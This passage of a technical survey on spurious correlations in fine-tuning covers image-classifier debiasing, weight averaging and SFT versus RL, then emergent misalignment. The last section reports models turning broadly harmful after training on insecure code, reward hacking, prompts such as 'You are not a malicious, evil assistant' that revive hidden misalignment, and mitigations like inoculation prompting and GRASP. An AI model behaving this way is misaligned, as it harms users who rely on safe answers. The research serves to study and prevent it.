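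Balancing the backgrounds changes the weights to (1, 0, 2)/5. The classifier now handles misleading backgrounds perfectly, but it fails when the object is misleading, with a margin of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. A developer who tests only the background would see the improvement and miss the new failure.

The UrbanCars dataset tests for this with composite pictures of a car on an urban or rural background, along with a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Here too, worst-group accuracy alone can fail to reveal that a model has exchanged one cue for the other, because the worst group is usually the one where both cues mislead.

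### Making an encoder ignore backgrounds

Last-layer retraining also needs pictures that break the correlation. If every waterbird in the available data is on water, the data can't be balanced. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the image encoder before anyone trains a classifier on the skewed data.

The method relies on a regularity in CLIP-style encoders. The vector for a bird in a forest is roughly the sum of the vectors for the bird alone and the forest alone. Over 300,000 composite pictures, the cosine between the composite's vector and this sum averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 for a classifier trained on ImageNet. However, these encoders place all natural images in a narrow cone, where even unrelated vectors are fairly similar, so the high cosines are weaker evidence of this regularity than they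 appear.

The method, called BAP, has two phases:

1. Cut out a bird, paste it onto K random backgrounds, and average the vectors that a frozen encoder produces. The average, or anchor, is roughly v_bird + (1/K) Σ v_background. As K grows, the second term approaches a constant that is the same for all birds and so can't help to tell them apart. Zaazou and Thomas use K = 10.
2. Train a copy of the encoder to give the bird's anchor for the same bird on new backgrounds. The loss is 1 minus the cosine between the copy's vector and the anchor.

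A developer then freezes the new encoder and trains a linear probe on the ordinary, skewed data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when 95% or 100% of the training birds are on their usual background. The control was trained on the same composite pictures, but with class labels instead of anchors.

| Encoder and method | 95% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, original | 61.6% | 24.5% |
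| CLIP, control | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| CLIP, BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| SigLIP 2, original | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| SigLIP 2, control | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| SigLIP 2, BAP | 93.2% | 92.7% |

The results in the 100% column are less remarkable because BAP's composites come from the same collections of birds and backgrounds as Waterbirds and include many waterbirds on land, although they include none of the birds in the test set. The size of the gain over the control also depends on the starting weights. With OpenAI's CLIP, the control reached 87.4% and BAP 91.1%, so most of the improvement there came simply from training on the composites.

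CounterAnimal is a harder test because its photographs are real. Zaazou and Thomas chose two pairs of similar birds (brambling and bulbul, ptarmigan and prairie chicken) and trained the probes on images in which bird and background were perfectly correlated. For both pairs, BAP raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoders. BAP also helped without a probe, raising SigLIP 2's zero-shot accuracy on the worst group of bramblings and bulbuls from 36.3% to 56.7%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

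The anchors mattered far more on these photographs than on Waterbirds. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two random vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on Waterbirds but 11.7% on bramblings and bulbuls. Average accuracy on that pair was 23.1%. Losing information about the birds' appearance would explain a fall to 50%, but not to 23.1%.

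The method also transferred to vehicles. An encoder trained on composites that included cars but no trucks gained 30 points on the worst group when the task was to tell cars from trucks in real photographs. The method needs few cut-out images, and 50 birds on enough different backgrounds came within 3% of the full result on Waterbirds.

As a side effect, the encoder loses most of its ability to recognize scenes. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell from 81% to 1% on oceans and from 93% to 0% on classrooms. This may be acceptable in a camera trap used for a single task, but the encoder is no longer a general-purpose model. BAP also can't separate features that occupy the same part of the picture, such as hair color and gender in CelebA.

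### Doing without group labels

Without group labels, a developer has to find the rare examples and judge whether a remedy worked. Average accuracy can be misleading. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM classifier averaged 98.1% and the retrained one 94.2%, so a developer choosing by average accuracy would keep the ERM classifier, which relies on backgrounds.

Kirichenko and colleagues observed that nearly every method that trains without group labels still uses them to choose its settings. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, for example, uses no group annotations "other than for model selection". *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* objects to this practice and adds that such methods assume that every combination of class and spurious feature occurs in the training data.

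The table lists the source of the settings for three methods in Zaazou and Thomas's comparison. AFR dates from 2023 and the other two from 2026.

| Method | What it does instead of using group labels | How the researchers chose its settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AFR | Refits the last layer on held-out training data, with more weight on examples that the model gets wrong | Tried six values and kept the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels |
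| DIAL | Splits image vectors with a sparse autoencoder and removes components that match a text prompt such as "water background" | Took the values from earlier work |
| BAP | Trains on cut-out objects pasted onto random backgrounds | Started from standard fine-tuning values and adjusted them by hand |

AFR reached 89.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds with CLIP, close to the 91.3% for last-layer retraining with group labels. However, AFR also used group labels, for tuning rather than training. DIAL, used zero-shot, raised CLIP from 51.3% to 59.7%. The AFR and DIAL results aren't directly comparable, since AFR trains on the task and DIAL doesn't. DIAL and BAP can work without group labels, but someone still has to know that the background is the problem.

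Other recent methods try to find the misleading feature themselves. *Project Probe Aggregate Efficient Fine Tuning for Group Robustness* (2025) first removes the directions that correspond to the class names from CLIP's image vectors. A classifier trained on the remainder has to rely mostly on other cues, such as the background, and the method uses its predictions to infer each image's group. It then trains a classifier for the inferred groups, corrects for their unequal sizes, and combines the groups' weights into one classifier per class. The method tunes less than 0.01% of the model's parameters.

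Like the methods in Qiu and colleagues' parity experiments, this method probably works best when the spurious feature is much easier to learn than the core one. Removing the class directions may help, because it makes the core feature harder to use.

*MAVias: Mitigate any Visual Bias* (2025) uses foundation models to identify potentially misleading features in each image, then trains a classifier to avoid encoding them. This addresses the Whac-A-Mole problem more directly because it can act on many features at once. The evaluation includes UrbanCars. On a nine-class version of ImageNet with unknown biases, its accuracy was 5 to 10 points higher than that of competing methods. Its success depends on how well the foundation models identify features that are irrelevant to the task.

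The A² method (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) avoids most of the tuning. It crops an image around the points where a small pretrained model's attention peaks and passes the crops to a larger pretrained encoder. It trains neither model on the new dataset, so it has few settings to choose. It scored 94.4% on the worst group in Waterbirds. Cropping removes the forest behind a gull, but it would do little for CelebA, where any crop that contains a person's hair is likely to show the face too.

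## Does fine-tuning destroy the robustness gained in pretraining?

Last-layer retraining leaves a pretrained model's representation unchanged. Full fine-tuning updates every layer, which usually raises accuracy on the new task but can lower accuracy on shifted data. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) measured both effects by fine-tuning a large CLIP model on ImageNet. Their remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to average the weights of the original and fine-tuned models.

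| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 (re-creation of ImageNet) | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |

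Fine-tuning helped on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles the training data, and hurt on the other four distribution shifts. Because ImageNet is mostly photographs, a network can lose much of what it learned from drawings without its training loss rising.

ImageNet accuracy doesn't show how much robustness a model loses in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a smaller CLIP model at two different learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points.

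### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan et al., 2022) traces the problem to the new output layer, which developers usually initialize with random weights. While this layer is still learning, gradient descent also changes the layers below it, but only in the directions that the training inputs cover.

A made-up model with two inputs shows why this matters:

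output = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained features and v is the new output layer. Suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has already found perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The model then only has to learn v = 2, but x₂ is always zero in the fine-tuning data.

Linear probing keeps the features fixed and gives v = 2, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together. With very small steps, it stops at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60, whose product is 2, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But b₂ stays at 1, because its gradient is proportional to x₂, which is 0 throughout training. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model therefore outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

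The remedy is to fit the output layer first and then fine-tune all the layers. In the example, v = 2 already gives zero error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. With imperfect features some error remains, but fine-tuning changes the lower layers less when it starts from a good output layer.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on six training sets and ten shifts, using CLIP and other pretrained encoders.

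| Method | Average in-distribution accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Out of distribution (OOD), full fine-tuning beat the linear probe only on the two test sets that closely replicate the training data. Stopping fine-tuning early didn't close the gap, even when the researchers used the OOD test data to choose the stopping point (61.3% for fine-tuning against 67.1% for the linear probe).

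The evidence for the mechanism is less clear. On one set of animal photographs, fitting the output layer before fine-tuning made the encoder's vectors change about a twentieth as much, as predicted. The theory also predicts that fine-tuning changes the vectors of OOD images less than those of in-distribution images. The OOD vectors did change less, but still 89% as much as the in-distribution ones. In the linear model, directions outside the training data don't change at all.

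A randomly initialized output layer can't be the whole cause either. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which was already 76.6% accurate on ImageNet, and fine-tuning still lowered average accuracy on the five distribution shifts from 73.4% to 68.6%.

### Averaging the weights

Their remedy, WiSE-FT, combines the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁

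Setting a to 0.5 worked well in most of the experiments. It raised average accuracy on the five shifts to 76.9%, higher than either model alone, and running the averaged model takes no more compute than running one of them.

If fine-tuning changes only the output layer, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose that, for a sketch of a lemon, the original model scores "lemon" 4 points above "tennis ball" and the fine-tuned model scores it 1 point below. The average puts "lemon" 1.5 points ahead. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the average often agrees with whichever model is better on that kind of image.

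This explanation doesn't carry over directly to networks in which every layer has changed. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives chance accuracy. Averaging seems to work here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and stays in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight line between θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights, though nobody has fully explained why. Penalizing distance from θ₀ during fine-tuning didn't work as well. Under shift, averaging still beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 points on camera-trap images, even though zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on both.

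*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to early and late checkpoints of a language model. The averaged model combines the varied answers of the early checkpoint with the accuracy of the late one, and is a better starting point for reinforcement learning than either checkpoint.

### Restricting the correction to a few directions

Another approach limits how a trained classifier can change. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, propose a method called MARLA, which freezes the classifier and learns a small correction from held-out examples. It gives each example a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the right label and γ sets how much the mistakes count. It then finds the k directions along which the weighted examples'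 vectors vary most, and computes

new scores = old scores + AᵀVᵀz

where z is the example's vector, V contains the k directions, and A is the only part that training changes. With ten directions and two classes, A has 20 entries, while the full two-class output layer of a ResNet-50 has 4,096 weights. The correction therefore has little room to memorize the held-out examples or learn new accidental correlations from them. The restriction doesn't by itself separate core from spurious features, however. One of the directions might represent the background, and training would then have to learn to discount it.

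On Waterbirds, retraining the whole output layer raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 82.0%, and the restricted correction raised it to 90.1%. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 56.4% with retraining and to 75.3% with the restricted correction, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6% with the correction. The gain on MNLI was only about three points. The researchers used no group labels, even for choosing settings, which they selected by accuracy on the worst class.

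Like last-layer retraining, MARLA leaves the encoder frozen, so it can't repair features that earlier fine-tuning distorted.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

For language models, the debate is about supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards answers that the model generates itself. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared them using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and two tasks: a card game in which the model must combine four card values to make 24, and street navigation from written directions. Both methods started from the same checkpoint and used equal amounts of computation.

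| Task | Change at test time | Start | After SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards, as text | J, Q and K count as 11, 12 and 13, not 10 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | Same | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Cards, as images | Red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, as text | "Left" and "right" instead of compass directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
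| Navigation, with images | Same | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Navigation, with images | Other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

SFT made the model worse under every shift, and RL made it better. But RL needed SFT first, because without it the model gave rambling answers that got no useful reward. RL also couldn't restore OOD accuracy to a checkpoint that SFT had overtrained. The gains depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from a checker. In the text card game, the gain under the new card values was 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.48 with one.

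### Fixed instructions

The instructions in Chu and colleagues' training data never changed, so a model could ignore them and still do well in training. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether this caused the failures. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In training, the moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, the prompt renamed them, for example as the digits 1 to 4. In a "fake" version, the prompt gave the new names but the game accepted only the old ones.

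The table shows success rates for a Qwen model. "Reasoning" means the training examples included written steps, and "varied" means each training prompt gave the moves different names.

| Training | Original names | Digits | Mixed symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT, answers only, varied | 91% | 89% | 84% | 9% | 0% |
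| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 80% | 22% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT, reasoning, varied | 100% | 98% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 55% | 10% | 0% |

The 93% in the first row shows that the model could still solve the puzzles but kept using the old names. Varying the names fixed that, and adding written reasoning helped with harder puzzles.

These results are strong evidence that fixed instructions caused much of the failure, but weaker evidence that SFT matches RL. Lin and colleagues used average test scores to choose the best checkpoints. Their RL baseline was also weak in places, and a Llama model solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles. The reasoning examples also came from a model that was trained with RL.

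### Longer training and more solutions

Stopping training too soon can also hide the benefits of SFT for other tasks. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the data, performance on other tasks had improved little or fallen. After eight passes, accuracy on a coding test was 55.1%, up from 37.5% for the original model, and accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 63.3%, up from 44.1%. Training on lower-quality solutions reduced both scores below the original model's, and weaker models gained less. Long training also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The study doesn't compare SFT with RL directly.

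Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compare reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They point out that RL typically trains on eight attempts per problem, whereas SFT often gets one correct solution. RL on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one solution per problem did worse, but it caught up when trained on as many attempts as RL, about 138,000, including incorrect ones. They suggest that the larger dataset helps because it covers more of the rarer solution methods.

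The best SFT data again came partly from an RL-trained model, which supplied 90% of the best mixture for Qwen2.5-7B and half of it for Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, SFT on that mixture scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for RL and 39.7 for SFT on solutions only from a larger model. Formatting may also explain some of the original gap. In one SFT run with a single solution per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. This is well below random guessing, probably because the model didn't give its answers in a format that could be scored.

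RL also selects its training problems automatically. In GRPO, a common RL method, each attempt's reward is compared with the average reward for attempts at the same problem. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, so training concentrates on problems of intermediate difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the generalization gap between SFT and RL in vision-language models by filtering the SFT data.

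### Staying close to the original model

RL might also preserve existing abilities better because it changes the model's behavior less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured the change by the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, averaged over inputs x from the new task:

KL = average over x of Σ_y π₀(y | x) log[π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

In the simplest experiment, any even digit counts as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. If the original model tends to answer "4", RL mostly makes that answer more likely, whereas SFT may train it to answer "0". Both methods solve the task, but SFT changes the model more.

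KL divergence predicted how much the model forgot, with an R² of 0.96 in this experiment and 0.71 for language models. How much the weights changed was not a consistent predictor. SFT forgot less than RL when the researchers chose the SFT labels to minimize the divergence, and it matched RL when trained on an RL-trained model's outputs. So the answers a model learns to give seem to matter more than the training algorithm.

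*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation between divergence and forgetting, 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) suggests that the way the weights change matters. Restoring the original singular vectors of a Llama model's weight matrices (their directions) recovered OOD accuracy, while restoring the singular values (the strengths along those directions) had less effect. However, keeping a model close to the original isn't enough to make it follow new instructions. When Lin and colleagues penalized divergence from the original model during SFT, it helped less than varying the prompts.

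### What remains of the claim

SFT on a narrow set of answers with fixed instructions can make a model less robust, but RL often avoids this. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that, inside language models, SFT quickly added specialized features while RL largely preserved the original representation. Disabling a small set of features reduced the RL-trained model's performance, and amplifying the same features in the original model improved its generalization.

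But SFT generalizes well, sometimes as well as RL, when it has varied prompts, good written solutions and enough training, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that SFT memorizes. RL's practical advantage is that it generates many suitable examples as it trains. The SFT runs that matched RL often used examples generated by RL.

Most developers can combine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that some methods appeared to beat SFT followed by RL because of bugs in the training software, and that SFT followed by RL did better once researchers fixed them. Other studies in the survey found that SFT can harm later RL and that early SFT checkpoints are better starting points than late ones, so the checkpoint that scores best after SFT may be the wrong one to continue from.

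## Can one control what else a language model learns from narrow fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a language model answers questions that have nothing to do with the task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on programs with hidden security flaws. The model then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as requests for personal advice. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, did not appear when the training data presented the same insecure code as educational.

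### A persona as a spurious feature

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as shortcut learning. Every training example combines a task, writing insecure code, with a persona, which is a consistent manner of responding. Here it is that of a programmer who hides flaws from the user. The two always occur together, so the training loss gives the model no reason to learn one without the other. A model's answer y to a prompt x can be written as a mixture over personas p:

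P(y | x) = Σₚ P(p | x) P(y | x, p)

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt, not just for coding requests. If this probability rises from almost zero to 5%, and the persona gives harmful answers 80% of the time, about 4% of the answers to unrelated questions will be harmful. Educational framing replaces the malicious persona with a teacher's, which does no harm on other prompts. Unlike the sentence templates that models used as signs of a subject area, the persona is a spurious feature of the output rather than the input.

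The persona account is plausible but not settled. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the reason narrow data has such broad effects "remains contested". In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment even by fine-tuning on harmless data in which the assistant expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Researchers also disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, both very large. Models learned the target task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90% of task performance. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. Further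 training seemed to reverse it quickly, but this effect mostly disappeared once they controlled for response length.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends heavily on whether researchers count incoherent answers. In their version of the insecure-code experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues classified 59.1% of answers as misaligned, but only 4.0% after removing incoherent ones.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

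Inoculation prompting can reduce such side effects with little extra effort. The developer fine-tunes the model on prompts that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Two teams published the idea in October 2025.

Tan and colleagues illustrate it with math questions whose answers are all in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose a developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish:

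1. Leave the questions and answers unchanged, but put "You always speak in Spanish" before each one.
2. Fine-tune the model on this data.
3. Use the model without the instruction.

GPT-4.1 trained this way answered general questions in English but still often used capitals. Without the added instruction in training, it used both Spanish and capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

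Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. As in the earlier two-feature example, training pushes on the weights with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the right response. If the original model would choose Spanish over English with a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction cuts the push toward Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the push toward capitals stays strong. This is much like gradient starvation, but the developer causes it deliberately.

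An experiment with invented associations supports this explanation. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". After this training, but not before it, that sentence worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well, so the explanation is incomplete.

For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It almost eliminated misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and on the odd tastes, but the models still learned the narrow behaviors. A similarly worded instruction that mentioned no fault in the code had no such effect. These results also suggest that in Betley and colleagues' educational control, the request for insecure code makes the insecure code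 unsurprising.

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on an ordinary shortcut. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed the correlation. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher sentiment recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

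The wording of the instruction matters. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best elicited the unwanted behavior from the original model usually worked best in training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model had never been trained to follow instructions, and no prompt elicited the behavior. Even changing one word can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did.

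### The trait can return

Inoculation can leave the unwanted trait in the model, where certain prompts can still elicit it. Tan and colleagues still got misaligned answers from inoculated models by using a system prompt that only said what kind of code the model writes. (Their paper gives the prompt's wording as "insecure code" in one place and "secure code" in another.) Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

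*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies for broad misalignment: inoculation prompting, mixing harmless examples into the training data, and fine-tuning on harmless examples afterward. All three could appear to succeed on standard tests, but when a prompt resembled the context of the harmful training data, the models were as broadly misaligned as models trained without them.

Some triggers are hard to anticipate. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inoculation Adapters* that even the prompt "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" can bring the misalignment back. A model seems to learn to associate the trait with a kind of prompt, and a negated instruction shares most of its words with the original. A developer who tests only the normal prompt would miss this misalignment.

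### Replacing the instruction with an adapter

Riché and colleagues' remedy supplies the unwanted trait through extra weights instead of words. They use LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added matrices, called an adapter:

1. Train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the task data, which contains both wanted and unwanted traits.
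3. Discard the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

In one test, the task data gave dangerous advice in French about extreme sports, and the goal was for the model to learn to write in French without becoming misaligned. The researchers trained the first adapter on ordinary chat questions with malicious answers, not on the sports data. Training it on examples from the task's own source worked no better.

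Because the first adapter is removed before the model is used, a user can't reactivate it with a prompt. Riché and colleagues tested three setups where inoculation prompting left unexpected triggers, and found no triggers added by the basic adapter method. An automated search for harmful prompts didn't find any either, though neither test can rule them out. The method also worked where instructions fail, for example when a safety-trained model refuses to produce hate speech on request.

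The basic version retained less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting. Variants with trainable gates, which control how strongly the first adapter acts, retained more but brought back some triggers. Averaged over nine setups, the adapter methods offered the best trade-offs, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell how large the advantage is.

### Adding a few clean examples

In ordinary inoculation, the model never sees the wanted trait without the instruction, so it may learn that the wanted trait also depends on the instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with stratified inoculation prompting, which requires a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In the main experiments, these were 5% of the data, repeated to fill 25% of the training run. They had varied prompts that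 did not ask for the unwanted trait, including explicit instructions to avoid it. All the other examples had the usual inoculation prompt.

The table shows two of the six setups, with scores from 0 to 100. The goal in one was to learn French without capitals, and in the other to learn to include historical context without giving dangerous sports advice. The scores for unwanted traits are averages over six kinds of prompt that don't ask for those traits.

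| Training | French (wanted) | Capitals (unwanted) | Historical context (wanted) | Dangerous advice (unwanted) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoculation prompting | 52.9 | 31.1 | 76.7 | 62.5 |
| Stratified inoculation | 71.2 | 5.2 | 83.0 | 31.6 |
| Only the clean 5%, repeated | 69.1 | 2.9 | 66.2 | 29.1 |
| Entirely clean data | 67.1 | 2.7 | 81.9 | 30.1 |

Stratified inoculation clearly beat ordinary inoculation in both setups. But in the French setup, the developer could have done about as well by training only on the clean 5% of the data. The mixed examples helped more with historical context, which the small clean set taught less well. In a setup about financial advice, training repeatedly on the clean set alone made nearly half of the model's responses unusable. Stratified inoculation did not always preserve the wanted trait better. In the financial setup, it scored 80.1 for technical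 terminology, compared with 87.9 for ordinary inoculation.

Stratified inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment in all three setups with harmful advice. With financial advice, for example, it fell from 28.5% to 12.6%. However, a model trained on entirely clean financial advice scored 17.4%, up from 3.3% before fine-tuning, so some of what this test counts as emergent misalignment doesn't come from the harmful examples.

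### GRASP: blocking one direction of change

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP, doesn't need a description or examples of the unwanted trait. It looks for the trait in the weight changes that ordinary fine-tuning produces:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way. For each weight matrix, this gives an update ΔW.
2. Find the leading singular vectors of ΔW, the unit vectors u and v for which uvᵀ is the strongest single component of the update. Treat this component as the spurious direction.
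3. Discard the update and start again from the original model. At every training step, replace the gradient G with G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ, which removes the part of G along that direction.

For example, if u and v are both (1, 0), the third step sets the top-left entry of a 2 × 2 gradient to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. The method also preserves whatever the pretrained model already stores along the direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods that delete a direction from the model's activations, since the model may need that information for the task.

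The method rests on three assumptions about the gradients of the training examples:

- **Coherence:** the unwanted trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, with only the strength varying.
- **Task complexity:** the task's average gradient is spread over many directions of similar strength. Insecure code, for instance, includes many kinds of flaw.
- **Surprise:** the original model doesn't expect the trait to accompany the task, so the trait's gradient is much larger than the task's average gradient.

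Let a be the average strength of the trait's gradient, m the size of the task's average gradient, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. If u* and v* are the trait's true directions, the researchers prove that

|u · u*| × |v · v*| ≥ 1 − 2m / (a√r) − a sampling error that shrinks with more data

A value of 1 means that the method found the trait exactly. With a = 4m and r = 25, the bound is 0.9, ignoring sampling error. If the task uses only one direction, the bound drops to 0.5. If the trait is weaker than the task, with a = 0.4m and r = 25, the bound is 0, so it provides no guarantee.

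GRASP can do harm when its assumptions fail. If the trait is weak or the task is simple, the strongest direction may belong to the task, and the third step would hinder learning it. If the trait occupies several directions, removing one leaves the rest. The researchers propose an extension that removes several, and recommend looking for a clear gap after the largest singular values. The first singular value was on average 2.3 times the second in the medical tests below and 2.8 times in the political tests. A gap shows that one direction dominates, but someone still has to judge whether that direction represents the trait or the task.

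The table shows the three tests. The task scores measure how often the model writes vulnerable code, how closely it imitates the bad medical advice, and how substantial its financial advice is.

| Training data | Side effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code (32-billion-parameter model) | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
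| Bad medical advice (1.5 billion) | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Right-leaning Reddit posts about finance (1.5 billion) | Rightward shift on other topics, on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

The first result is the strongest, because GRASP removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance, which would be unlikely if the task depended mostly on the blocked direction. But this took three passes through the data, one more than ordinary fine-tuning. With two passes, GRASP scored 86.2%, or 92% of the ordinary score. The misalignment test also used 800 answers to only eight questions, so it could have missed rarer or narrower misalignment.

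The fivefold reduction for medical advice is a difference of roughly 20 answers in 800. In the political test, GRASP more than halved the shift and led to better financial advice than ordinary fine-tuning. But the original model scored 1.69, well above both, so fine-tuning on these posts was harmful overall, and GRASP undid only about a quarter of the harm. The researchers didn't compare GRASP with inoculation prompting or early stopping, or test whether the misalignment returned under unusual prompts.

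### What a developer must know in advance

The methods differ most in what they require before training.

| Method | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the trait that the model can act on | Unexpected prompts can bring the trait back |
| Stratified inoculation | The same, plus some examples free of the trait | Mistaking mixed examples for clean ones lets the trait through |
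| Inoculation adapters | Examples of the trait, which can come from another source | The model may learn less of the wanted trait |
| GRASP | Neither a description nor examples | The strongest direction may not be the trait |

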